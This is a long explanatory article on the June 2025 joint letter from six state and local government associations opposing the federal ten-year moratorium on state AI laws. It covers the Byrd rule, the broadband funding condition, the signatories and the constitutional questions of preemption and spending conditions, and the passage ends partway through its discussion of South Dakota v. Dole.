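# The June 2025 letter from state and local government associations against the federal moratorium on state AI laws

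## What would the moratorium have stopped states and cities from doing?

On 26 June 2025 six national associations of state and local governments wrote to the four leaders of the US Congress, asking them to remove a ten-year ban on state and local AI laws from that summer's budget bill. Five days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban, usually called the moratorium, would have let states, counties and cities pass laws regulating AI but not enforce them. By then the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had counted over 75 new AI measures in 28 states and the Virgin Islands in 2025 alone, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025).

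### Preemption and the budget route

A valid federal law overrides any state or local law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress often preempts state rules to replace them with one national rule, but the moratorium contained no national rule. A state that required chatbots to disclose that they are machines would have had to stop enforcing that requirement, and no federal requirement would have replaced it unless Congress passed one separately.

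Supporters put the moratorium into H.R. 1, a large tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 as a reconciliation bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). Reconciliation is a procedure for bills about federal spending and revenue. These bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while ordinary bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate if opponents filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass the bill without any Democratic votes.

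In exchange, senators must follow the Byrd rule, which reserves this route for budget matters. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to a policy change, and the provision is then removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Before the floor debate, the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, reviews the bill and advises which provisions are open to that objection. The House has no equivalent rule, which largely explains why the moratorium changed between the two chambers.

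### What the House passed

Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first version of the moratorium on 11 May, two days before the committee was due to consider it. That version covered any state or local law "regulating" AI, according to *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that before the floor vote, the drafters narrowed the wording slightly and exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. The House then passed the bill by 215 votes to 214.

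Section 43201(c) of the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, as the House passed it, would have barred states and any unit of government below them, such as a county or a city, for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The ban would have covered existing laws as well as new ones. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, observed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress* that they were unlikely to bother with laws they could not enforce.

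Much of the ban's breadth came from the third item on that list, automated decision systems. The House defined these as any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics, that produces something like a score or a recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A formula that ranks rental applicants by missed payments would seem to qualify, though few people would call it AI. Steve Elkins, a Minnesota legislator who wrote his state's privacy law, told IAPP that the methods companies use to profile consumers form a continuum from simple regression to neural networks, and that no judge or jury would ever find the boundary.

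The House then listed what states could still enforce:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to speed up things like permits, zoning and procurement for it;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes that requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems that do comparable work;
- fees and bonds, if they are reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems;
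- any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

Tabin's (2025) *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, given to a Vermont committee, treats these as separate exemptions. Dowdall and Conover's *Congress considers moratorium on state and local AI lawmaking*, written for the National Association of Counties, does much the same, though it leaves out the criminal exemption.

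The House joined the first three exceptions with "and", which makes them hard to interpret. On a strict reading, a law would have had to pass all three tests to be exempt, including the test that its main purpose is to promote AI, and almost no ordinary statute could. If passing any one test were enough, nearly every AI law in the country would have been exempt, because a law that charges no fee passes the third test automatically. A court would probably have settled on a reading in between, exempting laws that promote AI and laws that treat AI like everything else. Otherwise the clause about generally applicable laws would have had almost no effect.

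### Four laws under the House text

The moratorium would have blocked a state law that bans biased hiring software and makes vendors test their products for racial bias before employers use them. Such a law puts performance and documentation requirements on an automated decision system, and none of the moratorium's exceptions fits it. The state's ordinary employment discrimination law would probably have remained in force, so a rejected applicant could still have sued the employer afterwards. Even that is uncertain, because the text compares AI with other "models and systems" that do the same job, and a human recruiter is neither a model nor a system.

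The House text does not settle how the moratorium would have applied to a city's own purchase and use of AI. A city council might pass an ordinance that bars the police from using facial recognition and requires every department to assess an AI product's risks before buying it. The ordinance is a law that restricts AI, and the exception for procurement covers only rules that make AI easier to buy. Cantwell's release lists laws on government's own purchase and use of AI among those the moratorium would have blocked, and Dowdall and Conover report that counties feared losing control over both. But a city that decides not to buy a product is not enforcing a law against anyone. Most likely, the ordinance would have been unenforceable, but the city could still have made individual purchasing decisions.

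The criminal law on AI-made child abuse images would have stayed in force, as Tabin told the Vermont legislators. But victims would have lost the right to sue for damages over AI-generated sexual images, according to Cantwell's release. The exemption depended on the type of penalty, not the subject of the law, so in principle a state might have kept some of its other AI rules by making violations a misdemeanour.

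The general consumer-fraud statute, which forbids deceiving customers by any means, would most likely have survived. It is hard to describe as a law "regulating" AI, and even if a court saw it that way, it is the standard example of a generally applicable law. The doubt comes from the stray "and", and from how judges would treat general statutes with a few clauses that apply mainly to software, most obviously privacy laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) that it was reasonable to think California could go on enforcing its privacy law, but that "we can't count on" courts agreeing. Elkins thought the profiling rules in Minnesota's privacy act would probably fall. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who had led similar efforts there, told IAPP that he did not expect the moratorium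 to cover existing privacy laws.

### From a ban to a funding condition

The moratorium as the House passed it was clearly at risk under the Byrd rule. Section 43201 gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise its own computer systems with AI, but states received none of that money and the ban did not depend on it. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said, "That sounds to me like a policy change," and told Fortune (2025) that he thought the moratorium was unlikely to get through.

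On 5 June Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, released a rewritten version of the moratorium. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The new version, printed in full in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund from the 2021 infrastructure law that pays states to extend high-speed internet. It added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure. States would have to certify that they were complying with the moratorium, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency in charge of BEAD, could take grants back from those that were not.

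Cruz's version also changed the exceptions. It dropped the exemption for criminal penalties, which had most clearly protected the law on AI-made abuse images. It still exempted generally applicable laws but no longer required them to treat AI and other systems the same way, which made the fraud statute a little safer.

Tying the ban to a grant helped because of how the Byrd rule counts budget effects. A bare order to stop enforcing state laws moves no federal money. A condition on a grant helps decide who gets federal money, so the same ban can pass as one of the terms on which the government spends. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) gives this as the reason the rewrite smoothed the path. There were smaller aids as well. Axios (2025) reported that parts of the section now had a cost estimate from the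 Congressional Budget Office (CBO) showing a small budget effect, and that $25 million set aside for negotiating bulk contracts for AI infrastructure had also helped. (Whether Congress may constitutionally attach such a condition is a separate question from whether Senate rules allow it.)

The central sentence of Cruz's moratorium was still a flat prohibition. It said, in effect, that a state "may not enforce" its AI laws, and it didn't mention the grant. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that the 5 June text therefore bound all states, whether or not they took broadband money. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a legal memo drafted on 26 June, saw a related problem in the later text. A company that a state sued under an AI law could probably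 raise the moratorium in court as a defence. In their view, a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws counts as a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, but giving outside companies a right to hold the state to that promise does not.

### What the parliamentarian decided

The parliamentarian gives this advice in private, so public accounts of it come from senators and their staff. On Saturday 21 June, the Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee announced that the moratorium would not face a 60-vote objection under the Byrd rule. MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025) quotes their release, which added that such advice is not a judgement on a policy's merits. The version she had cleared already called the moratorium a "temporary pause", but it would still have lasted ten years.

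Cruz published an updated text on Wednesday 25 June, and by the next day the parliamentarian's approval was in doubt. *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (Axios, 2025) quoted Cantwell as saying that "last night they said they had to re-write it". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican opponent of the moratorium, told Axios he understood that the parliamentarian had reopened her review, which he called "unusual but wonderful". Cruz's office would not discuss the consultations and suggested that the Democrats were engaged in wishful thinking. On Friday 27 June the parliamentarian affirmed that the provision could stay in the bill, according to *Senate Says AI Is In, Some Spectrum Parts Out Of Budget Bill* (Bublé, 2025).

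### Which money was at stake

According to Axios' source, the parliamentarian was troubled that nobody could tell whether the condition covered the new $500 million or the whole $42.45 billion. The answer determined how voluntary the moratorium was. After setting aside $25 million for bulk contracts, an even split of the new money among the 56 states and territories in the programme would give each about $8.5 million. An even split of the original fund would give each about $760 million. A state could turn down $8.5 million to keep its AI laws, but hardly any could turn down $760 million.

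The two sides of the Senate Commerce Committee disagreed about which funding carried the moratorium's conditions. According to the Republican majority's one-page summary, the conditions applied "if - and only if" a state chose to take some of the new $500 million. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that all the older money had already been obligated (formally committed to the states) and that the CBO had confirmed that only the new sum was covered (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). Cantwell replied the same day that the text attached the conditions to the full $42 billion (Senate Commerce Committee, *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation*, 2025).

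According to a rebuttal of Cruz's claim on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the condition applied to money obligated under "this section", which meant the whole BEAD statute. The bill also gave NTIA power to cancel existing commitments. If the agency cancelled a state's grant and then reissued it, the new condition would apply. This was plausible because states still needed federal approval before they could spend their grants on construction, and the Commerce Department had rewritten the programme's rules earlier that month.

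The text supports Cantwell's warning more than Cruz's reassurance, though not completely. A state that accepted any of the new money would plainly have put its older grant at risk. Cruz's office accepted this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). A state that declined the new money could reasonably have argued that nothing had changed, but NTIA and the courts might have disagreed. Arnold and Bullock thought a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion, though they said this was not certain. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the programme, gave states little reason to expect leniency. On 25 June he wrote that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which is hard to reconcile with a condition that applied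 only to an optional $500 million grant.

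## Who signed the joint letter, and what did it ask for?

The six associations sent their letter on 26 June, the day after Lutnick promised a single national standard. They opposed tying the moratorium to any federal funds, so they did not take sides in the dispute over which broadband money was at stake. Five of the six belong to the "Big 7", the seven main associations of state and local governments in the United States, and the sixth is from outside the group, although people often describe the letter as the work of the Big 7.

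### The Big 7

The Big 7 are nonpartisan associations of state and local government officials. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism, the oldest grew out of a 1908 White House meeting of governors, and the newest, for state legislators, dates from 1975. ICMA, the city and county managers' association, describes on its website whom each of the seven represents. The last row of the table lists the outside signatory.

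| Association | Whom it represents | Signed the joint letter? |
|---|---|---|
| National Governors Association (NGA) | Governors | No |
| National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) | State legislators and their staff | No |
| Council of State Governments (CSG) | All three branches of state government | Yes |
| National Association of Counties (NACo) | County governments | Yes |
| National League of Cities (NLC) | Cities, towns and villages | Yes |
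| U.S. Conference of Mayors (USCM) | Mayors of cities with at least 30,000 people | Yes |
| International City/County Management Association (ICMA) | Appointed local administrators, such as city managers | Yes |
| National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), not in the Big 7 | The officials in charge of states' information technology | Yes |

The members of these associations belong to both parties and disagree about a great deal, but the Center for the Study of Federalism argues that they share some interests simply because they all work below the federal level. They do not want Congress to preempt their laws or give them new duties without funding. They also want federal grants to arrive predictably so they can plan their budgets. The Senate version of the moratorium threatened both their laws and their grants.

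The Constitution gives state governments few formal ways to press these interests in Washington, and the associations partly fill that gap. According to ICMA, the heads of the seven meet regularly and often write to Congress together about pending bills. In *Big Seven National Coalition Affirms State and Local Leadership Partnership*, Clarence Anthony (2026), who heads the NLC and signed the joint letter, reports that all seven met in Oklahoma City and agreed to coordinate their response to "federal over-reach".

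The seven associations do not sign every joint appeal together. All seven signed a November 2025 letter about the federal government shutdown. But NACo's *County Countdown* (2025) lists all except the NGA as objecting in February 2025 to proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

### Who was missing in June

Neither NCSL nor the NGA has publicly explained why it did not sign the joint letter. NCSL's officers had asked the Senate to reject the moratorium two days before the letter, so NCSL's reason cannot have been opposition to the letter's main request.

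The NGA's absence is harder to interpret, since governors disagreed about the moratorium. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, chaired the NGA at the time. In 2024 he had signed one of the first broad state laws on AI, which aimed to stop algorithms from discriminating in areas like hiring and housing, but even then he asked for a federal solution. His office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he supported preempting state law "for several years" while Congress worked out a national policy. Seventeen Republican governors took the opposite view the day after the joint letter. The NGA has not said whether this disagreement affected its decision, and it sometimes stays out of joint appeals on other subjects, as it did with the Medicaid statement.

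NASCIO had already objected to the House text on its own, which helps explain why it joined the letter. In its earlier statement, NASCIO argued that states "have not had the luxury of waiting for federal action on AI policy" and so had written their own standards. By 21 May, both NASCIO and CSG had urged congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, according to Tabin. When the joint letter came out, NASCIO announced that it had joined "other state and local associations" and did not call them the Big 7.

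### The text of the letter

The letter makes its argument in five paragraphs, and NASCIO (2025) published it in full. The associations addressed it to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers and copied every member of Congress. The House mattered too, because it would have to vote again on any changes the Senate made.

In the letter's opening paragraph, the associations opposed both a federal moratorium on state and local AI policymaking and "the conditioning of any federal funds" on compliance with it.

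The associations said they represented the country's 50 states, 3,069 counties and 19,000 cities, but this does not mean that each of those governments had approved the letter. The six people who signed it were all chief executives or executive directors employed by the associations, which is normal for this kind of lobbying. Members usually set an association's general policies (at the Conference of Mayors, for example, each city has one vote), and staff then write and lobby in the members' name. The governors' and legislatures' own associations did not sign, so the claim to represent all 50 states depended on CSG and NASCIO. The claim was reasonable because CSG serves every branch of state government and receives money from state budgets, but Colorado's governor clearly disagreed with the letter.

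The local side of the claim was stronger. Four of the six signatories represent counties, cities or the people who manage them.

Before criticizing Congress, the associations wrote that they were "enthusiastic" about AI and were already bringing it into public services, including traffic systems, infrastructure, permitting and public safety. Dowdall and Conover connect this use of AI with the case for local rules, arguing that counties' obligation to protect residents' data and privacy grew as they adopted the technology. The emphasis on adoption probably also helped the associations answer the suspicion that states and cities wanted to regulate AI because they disliked it.

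The associations then wrote that Congress would be committing "significant overreach into state and local authority", almost the same phrase NCSL had used in May. They somewhat overstated what the moratorium would do. They wrote that it would stop state and local governments from "enacting any policy or law" on AI, but the House and Senate versions both banned enforcement rather than enactment, and both exempted some kinds of law. As Cantwell had pointed out, the difference between banning enforcement and banning enactment may not have mattered much in practice. The exemptions mattered more, and the associations did not mention them in the letter.

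In the letter's third paragraph, the associations warned of "immeasurable negative consequences" if states and cities could not act for ten years, "particularly in the likely absence of federal statutes". The moratorium itself did not provide any such statutes. The associations also described state and local regulation so far as "highly measured and selective", but gave no evidence for this and did not name any law that the moratorium would have blocked. NCSL's figures from that spring show that legislators in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico had introduced about 550 AI bills in 2025, which does not seem very selective, but that only a small fraction of those had become law by June.

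In the fourth paragraph, the associations argued that the funding condition "unfairly penalizes communities", above all rural and underserved ones, that depend on federal technology money. They did not name BEAD, but their examples all depend on a fast internet connection: telemedicine, distance learning, precision agriculture (farming guided by detailed data about each field), online commerce and telework. The unfairness they had in mind was that a remote county might lose its broadband project because the state legislature chose to keep its AI laws, a decision in which the county had no part.

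The letter closes with two requests. The associations urged Congress:

- to remove the moratorium from the budget reconciliation text;
- to "oppose any future attempts to preempt" state and local governments' power to regulate AI.

Congress could meet the first request by deleting one section of one bill. The second is much broader because it has no time limit and makes no exception for a future federal law with real protections. Read literally, it would rule out even a strict national standard that displaced a weaker state one. The associations gave no separate argument for this broader request. The letter's points about the lack of federal rules all support the first request, but they would be much weaker against a bill that supplied such rules.

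### NCSL's separate campaign

NCSL had a policy on AI preemption before anyone proposed the moratorium. Its members unanimously adopted a resolution on AI at its August 2024 summit, according to Tabin, who lobbies Congress on technology for the organisation. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* explains that NCSL uses its resolutions to tell the federal government what state legislatures want from it, not to give legislators model bills.

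Representative Jason Saine introduced the resolution, and NCSL published his draft ahead of the summit. He warned that preemption "could interfere with state efforts" to meet the needs of their own residents and businesses, and could undermine public trust in AI. He urged Congress to consult states when writing AI laws, to let them pass their own, and not to "usurp" their power in areas they have traditionally overseen. His draft still included a substantial federal role, including a public education campaign about AI and long-term research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation.

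Tabin said NCSL supported a strong federal baseline of rights and safety protections that states could add to. This is a narrower demand than the joint letter's second request, in which the six associations asked Congress to oppose preemption of any kind. NCSL was prepared to let a federal baseline displace weaker state rules, as long as states could go further.

The resolution gave NCSL's staff grounds to act as soon as the House text appeared. Its chief executive, Tim Storey, wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 May, the day the committee was due to take up the bill. NCSL (2025) publicised the letter the next day, citing the count of 550 bills and quoting the letter's statement that "legislative flexibility is essential". A week later Tabin told Vermont legislators that another letter, to the full House, would follow within days. NCSL wrote again on 5 June, the day Cruz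 released his rewritten version.

NCSL's last letter, sent to senators on 24 June, came from elected legislators. Wayne Harper, a Republican leader of the Utah Senate and NCSL's president, signed it with the organisation's executive committee (NCSL, 2025). The other signatories included Marcus Evans, an Illinois Democrat, and Barry Usher, a Montana Republican, according to Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision*. By then the moratorium was tied to BEAD, and the legislators objected to that too. They asked senators to work with state leaders on AI "without coercion or federal overreach". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes a passage from this letter first.

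### The other appeals to Congress

The joint letter came late in the campaign, after state officials had been writing to Congress for over six weeks. The largest groups of officials signed their letters as individuals, not through an association.

| Date (2025) | Who signed | What they asked of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 40 state attorneys general | Reject the House committee's provision |
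| 3 June | 260 state legislators | Reject preemption in this year's budget bill and work on AI policy instead |
| 24 June | NCSL's president and executive committee | Reject the moratorium and work with state leaders |
| 26 June | NACo, NASCIO, CSG, USCM, ICMA and NLC | Remove the moratorium and oppose any future preemption |
| 27 June | 17 Republican governors | Remove the moratorium before the bill reaches the president |

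The attorneys general wrote while the bill was still in the House. As their states' chief legal officers, they would have been barred by the moratorium from bringing cases under their states' AI laws. *Attorney General Mayes Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, lists the attorneys general of Colorado, Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont first, two of them Democrats and two Republicans. Colorado's attorney general campaigned against the moratorium although the state's governor favoured preemption.

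StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* reported that the legislators' letter had signatories from all 50 states. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina representative, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota senator, led the letter. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. These 260 signatories were a small minority of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, but the near-even party split made it hard to dismiss their objection as partisan. The legislators were more conciliatory towards Congress than the six associations. They welcomed its attention to AI and asked for "the enactment, rather than the erasure, of thoughtful AI policy solutions", according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

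Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organised the last of these letters, and the Republican Governors Association, a party organisation separate from the NGA, published it. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) covered the letter on 27 June. The governors wrote only to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, both Republicans, and began by praising the rest of the bill.

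The governors also gave examples, which the associations had not. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required companies to disclose when a customer was dealing with an AI. The governors feared that the moratorium would block laws like these for ten years. They argued that taking that power from the states without "a thoughtful public debate" was the opposite of what the country's founders had intended. The Senate Commerce Committee reprinted this passage in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The six associations had a wider membership, but the governors were telling their own party's leaders that they wanted the bill to pass without the moratorium.

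## How strong were the federalism arguments?

The six associations accused Congress of "significant overreach" but cited no part of the Constitution and no court case. NCSL went further in its letter of 5 June, claiming that the moratorium would infringe the states' constitutional authority. Congress can intrude on state business unwisely without breaking the law, so a charge of overreach does not by itself show that the moratorium was unconstitutional. The moratorium was probably lawful in most of its applications, though no court has ruled on anything quite like it.

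### Could Congress stop states from enforcing AI laws?

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, but that clause does not give Congress the power to legislate, so Congress needs another source of authority. For AI, that would be its power to regulate interstate commerce, which courts read broadly. *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, an article on AI and the commerce power, cites Gonzales v. Raich (2005), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use.

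Goodman (2025), a law professor at Rutgers, doubted in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* that Congress's power over interstate commerce covered the whole moratorium. The paper's example was a Tennessee company that makes AI products for Tennessee schools. But the House text covered only systems "entered into interstate commerce", and most software crosses state lines at some point. A court would more likely have exempted a few local systems than struck down the moratorium.

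The anti-commandeering rule was a harder obstacle. Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state governments. In 1992 the Supreme Court used this rule to stop Congress from making states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it on federal terms. In 1997 the Court used it to stop Congress from making local police run background checks on gun buyers.

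In *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a provision of the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA) that barred states from authorising sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The federal government argued that forbidding a state to pass a law is different from ordering it to pass one. The Court called that distinction "empty" and struck the provision down.

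This seems to invalidate a moratorium under which no state "may enforce" its AI laws, but the Court also explained when a federal law validly preempts state law. Congress must be using a power that the Constitution gives it, and the provision must be "best read as one that regulates private actors". A provision that gives private actors a right meets the second condition. The Court's example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids states to "enact or enforce any law" relating to airlines' rates, routes or services. Although this is worded like an order to the states, the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to do business free of such state rules.

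| Federal law | What states could not do | What private companies gained | Federal rules in the same area |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASPA | Authorise sports betting | Nothing | Limits on private betting conducted under state law |
| Airline Deregulation Act | Regulate rates, routes or services | Freedom from those state rules | Federal airline regulation |
| The moratorium | Enforce most AI laws | Freedom from those laws, though the text did not call this a right | None specific to AI |

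Legal writers disagreed about which of the two older laws the moratorium resembled. David Rubenstein, a law professor, argued in Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) that the moratorium was plainly like PASPA because it did not regulate private conduct and no federal framework governed private AI, whereas the airline law was part of a comprehensive federal scheme. He also argued that a private right must be more than a by-product of a ban on state action. Otherwise, Congress could turn almost any order to the states into preemption by pointing to whoever benefits from it. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), Hung saw a similar tension with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

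Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, thinks a moratorium without federal rules would be a bad idea but constitutional. In *Moratoria After Murphy*, he points out that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because too little federal regulation stood behind it. If Congress repealed the federal duties in a valid scheme but kept the preemption clause, he argues, the repeal could hardly turn the clause into an order to the states. Courts also strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated, and Riggs argues that Congress can surely do by statute what the Constitution already does. On his reading, a moratorium gives people and companies a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law.

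Riggs has the better argument, at least for laws on private companies. The moratorium would have given AI companies immunity from state AI laws, whereas PASPA gave betting companies nothing because it made states keep their betting bans. *Murphy* would still matter under his reading, since Congress still could not force states to keep restrictions on private conduct. Rubenstein's objection does show what was new about the moratorium, however. Congress deregulated airlines after decades of regulating them, but it had never regulated AI.

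The moratorium was more vulnerable where a state was regulating itself. Goodman mentions a Texas bill that would require state agencies to disclose when they use AI to deal with the public. Blocking a law like that would mainly stop a state from instructing its own officials, and it is hard to see what private right would be involved.

The associations also made the intrusion sound more severe than it was by describing the moratorium as a ban on enacting laws. In *Murphy*, the Court compared a ban on passing laws to placing federal officers in state legislatures to stop votes, but the House text left legislators free to vote. The difference probably would not have decided a court case, since the airline law also bans states from enacting laws.

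### State experiments and the patchwork

Defenders of state power often call the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. One state can try a policy, and the others can copy it if it works or avoid it if it fails. The 260 legislators who wrote on 3 June used this argument, warning that the moratorium "would freeze policy innovation" when experiments were vital, according to IAPP. The argument is especially strong for AI because nobody yet knows which rules work. Rubenstein adds in Just Security that even a failed bill can be informative. California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models reduce the risk of catastrophes, never became law, but it forced companies that had told Congress they supported oversight to take a position on a specific proposal.

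Business groups answered that one state's experiment affects all the others. On 9 June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and a coalition made up mostly of state and local chambers wrote to the Senate's leaders in support of the moratorium. They argued that companies want to sell one product nationwide and will design it to comply with the rules of whichever states regulate AI. People in states that chose not to regulate would still get a more limited product.

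Federalism can also support preemption, because if California's rules shape what a company sells in Texas, Texans are living under choices made by legislators they cannot vote out. National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) compares the situation with the 1780s, when James Madison complained to Thomas Jefferson that separate state regulations produced quarrels instead of achieving a common aim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) warned that the moratorium would create a regulatory vacuum, but accepted that preemption would in principle give developers more consistent rules.

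The coalition's evidence was weaker than its reasoning. It cited more than 1,000 AI bills that year, but most bills never become law. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that most state AI laws dealt with specific harms and that only 26 contained broad mandates for the private sector. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 laws. The two counts do not cover exactly the same laws, but they suggest that the moratorium would have reached well beyond the rules most likely to force a company to redesign its products.

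The coalition also reported that 25% of small business owners were avoiding AI tools because of "legal or compliance issues". That figure came from a September 2024 Chamber report, published before the 2025 bills, and it covers legal worries of any kind.

The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends on what the states regulate. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, called the patchwork of state privacy laws "not ideal" but "manageable", because the laws share many concepts, according to IAPP. He thought a patchwork of rules for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, would be "really damaging". A developer typically trains such a model once and releases it everywhere, so different state requirements for the model itself are hard to satisfy. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), which supports the moratorium, gives the example of bills in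 New York and Illinois that would each have imposed their own reporting rules and outside audits on developers.

Hiring tools and school software are easier to adapt to local rules, and states have long regulated employment and education. According to Goodman, Thierer himself had earlier proposed a narrower moratorium aimed mainly at new general-purpose AI regulators. The patchwork argument supports a moratorium like that much better than it supports a ban that also covered rent scores and insurance formulas.

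### What would have replaced the state laws?

One of the strongest arguments in the associations' letter was that federal law was unlikely to replace the state laws the moratorium would block. Tom Kemp, who runs California's privacy agency, told IAPP that under the moratorium there was "nothing to fall back on". Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator who had just steered an AI law through the Texas House, thought Congress was still "quite a ways away" from protecting his constituents.

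Supporters of the moratorium replied that generally applicable law would still protect people. Frazier and Thierer list consumer protection, civil rights and product defect law, among others, and quote a 2024 letter in which the Massachusetts attorney general advised that existing state laws applied to AI as they would in any other context. The associations did not address this point in their letter. General fraud laws would probably have survived, so the moratorium would have left a smaller gap in protection than the associations implied.

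But general laws mostly work after the harm has happened. A rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination only if she finds out that software rejected her and can get evidence of how it treats people like her. Disclosure and testing rules produce that evidence, and the moratorium would have blocked them.

Frazier and Thierer suggest that a state could instead strengthen its general anti-discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". That example shows how hard it would have been to draft a law that avoided the ban, because automated decision systems were one of the three things the House text stopped states from regulating. To be safe, the state would have had to apply the same rule to lending decisions made without such a system.

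The other reply was that a pause would give Congress time to act. Alliance for the Future (2025), a group that lobbied for the moratorium, called this "breathing room". Congress has paused state rules before without replacing them. In 1998 the Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce. Frazier and Thierer treat it as a successful precedent, but Goodman objects that it covered one well-defined kind of rule, taxes, and initially lasted only three years.

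Congress made that law's temporary tax ban permanent in 2016, which also weakens the argument about time. The AI moratorium did not require Congress to write rules in the meantime, and companies that already had relief from state laws would have had less reason to press for federal ones. The associations' forecast was correct in the short term. Eight months after the Senate vote, there was still no significant federal AI statute, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

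### Could Congress attach the moratorium to broadband money?

Congress can pay states to do things that it could not order them to do. The Supreme Court set out the limits in South Dakota v. Dole (1987), a case about a federal law that withheld 5% of highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. Under *Dole*, a funding condition is valid if:

- the spending serves the general welfare;
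- the condition is clear enough for states to know what they are accepting;
- the condition relates to the purpose of the federal programme;
- the condition does not require states to violate the Constitution;
- the offer does not amount to coercion.

The Court upheld the drinking-age condition, and for the next 25 years lawyers thought the coercion test had almost no force, according to Baker (2013). That changed with National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012), usually called *NFIB*. Congress had expanded Medicaid and threatened to withdraw all Medicaid money, including money for the existing programme, from states that refused to take part. Chief Justice John Roberts compared the threat to a gun to the head. The Court left the expansion in place but removed the threat to existing funds, which made the expansion voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid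 and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* explains.

States would have had a good argument that the condition in Cruz's moratorium was unclear. Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about which money it covered, so a governor deciding whether to accept it could hardly have known how much was at risk.

How closely the condition related to the programme also depended on which money it covered. States could spend the new $500 million on AI infrastructure, so a condition about AI laws had some connection to that money. The original fund was for broadband, which has little to do with, for example, a state law against biased hiring software.

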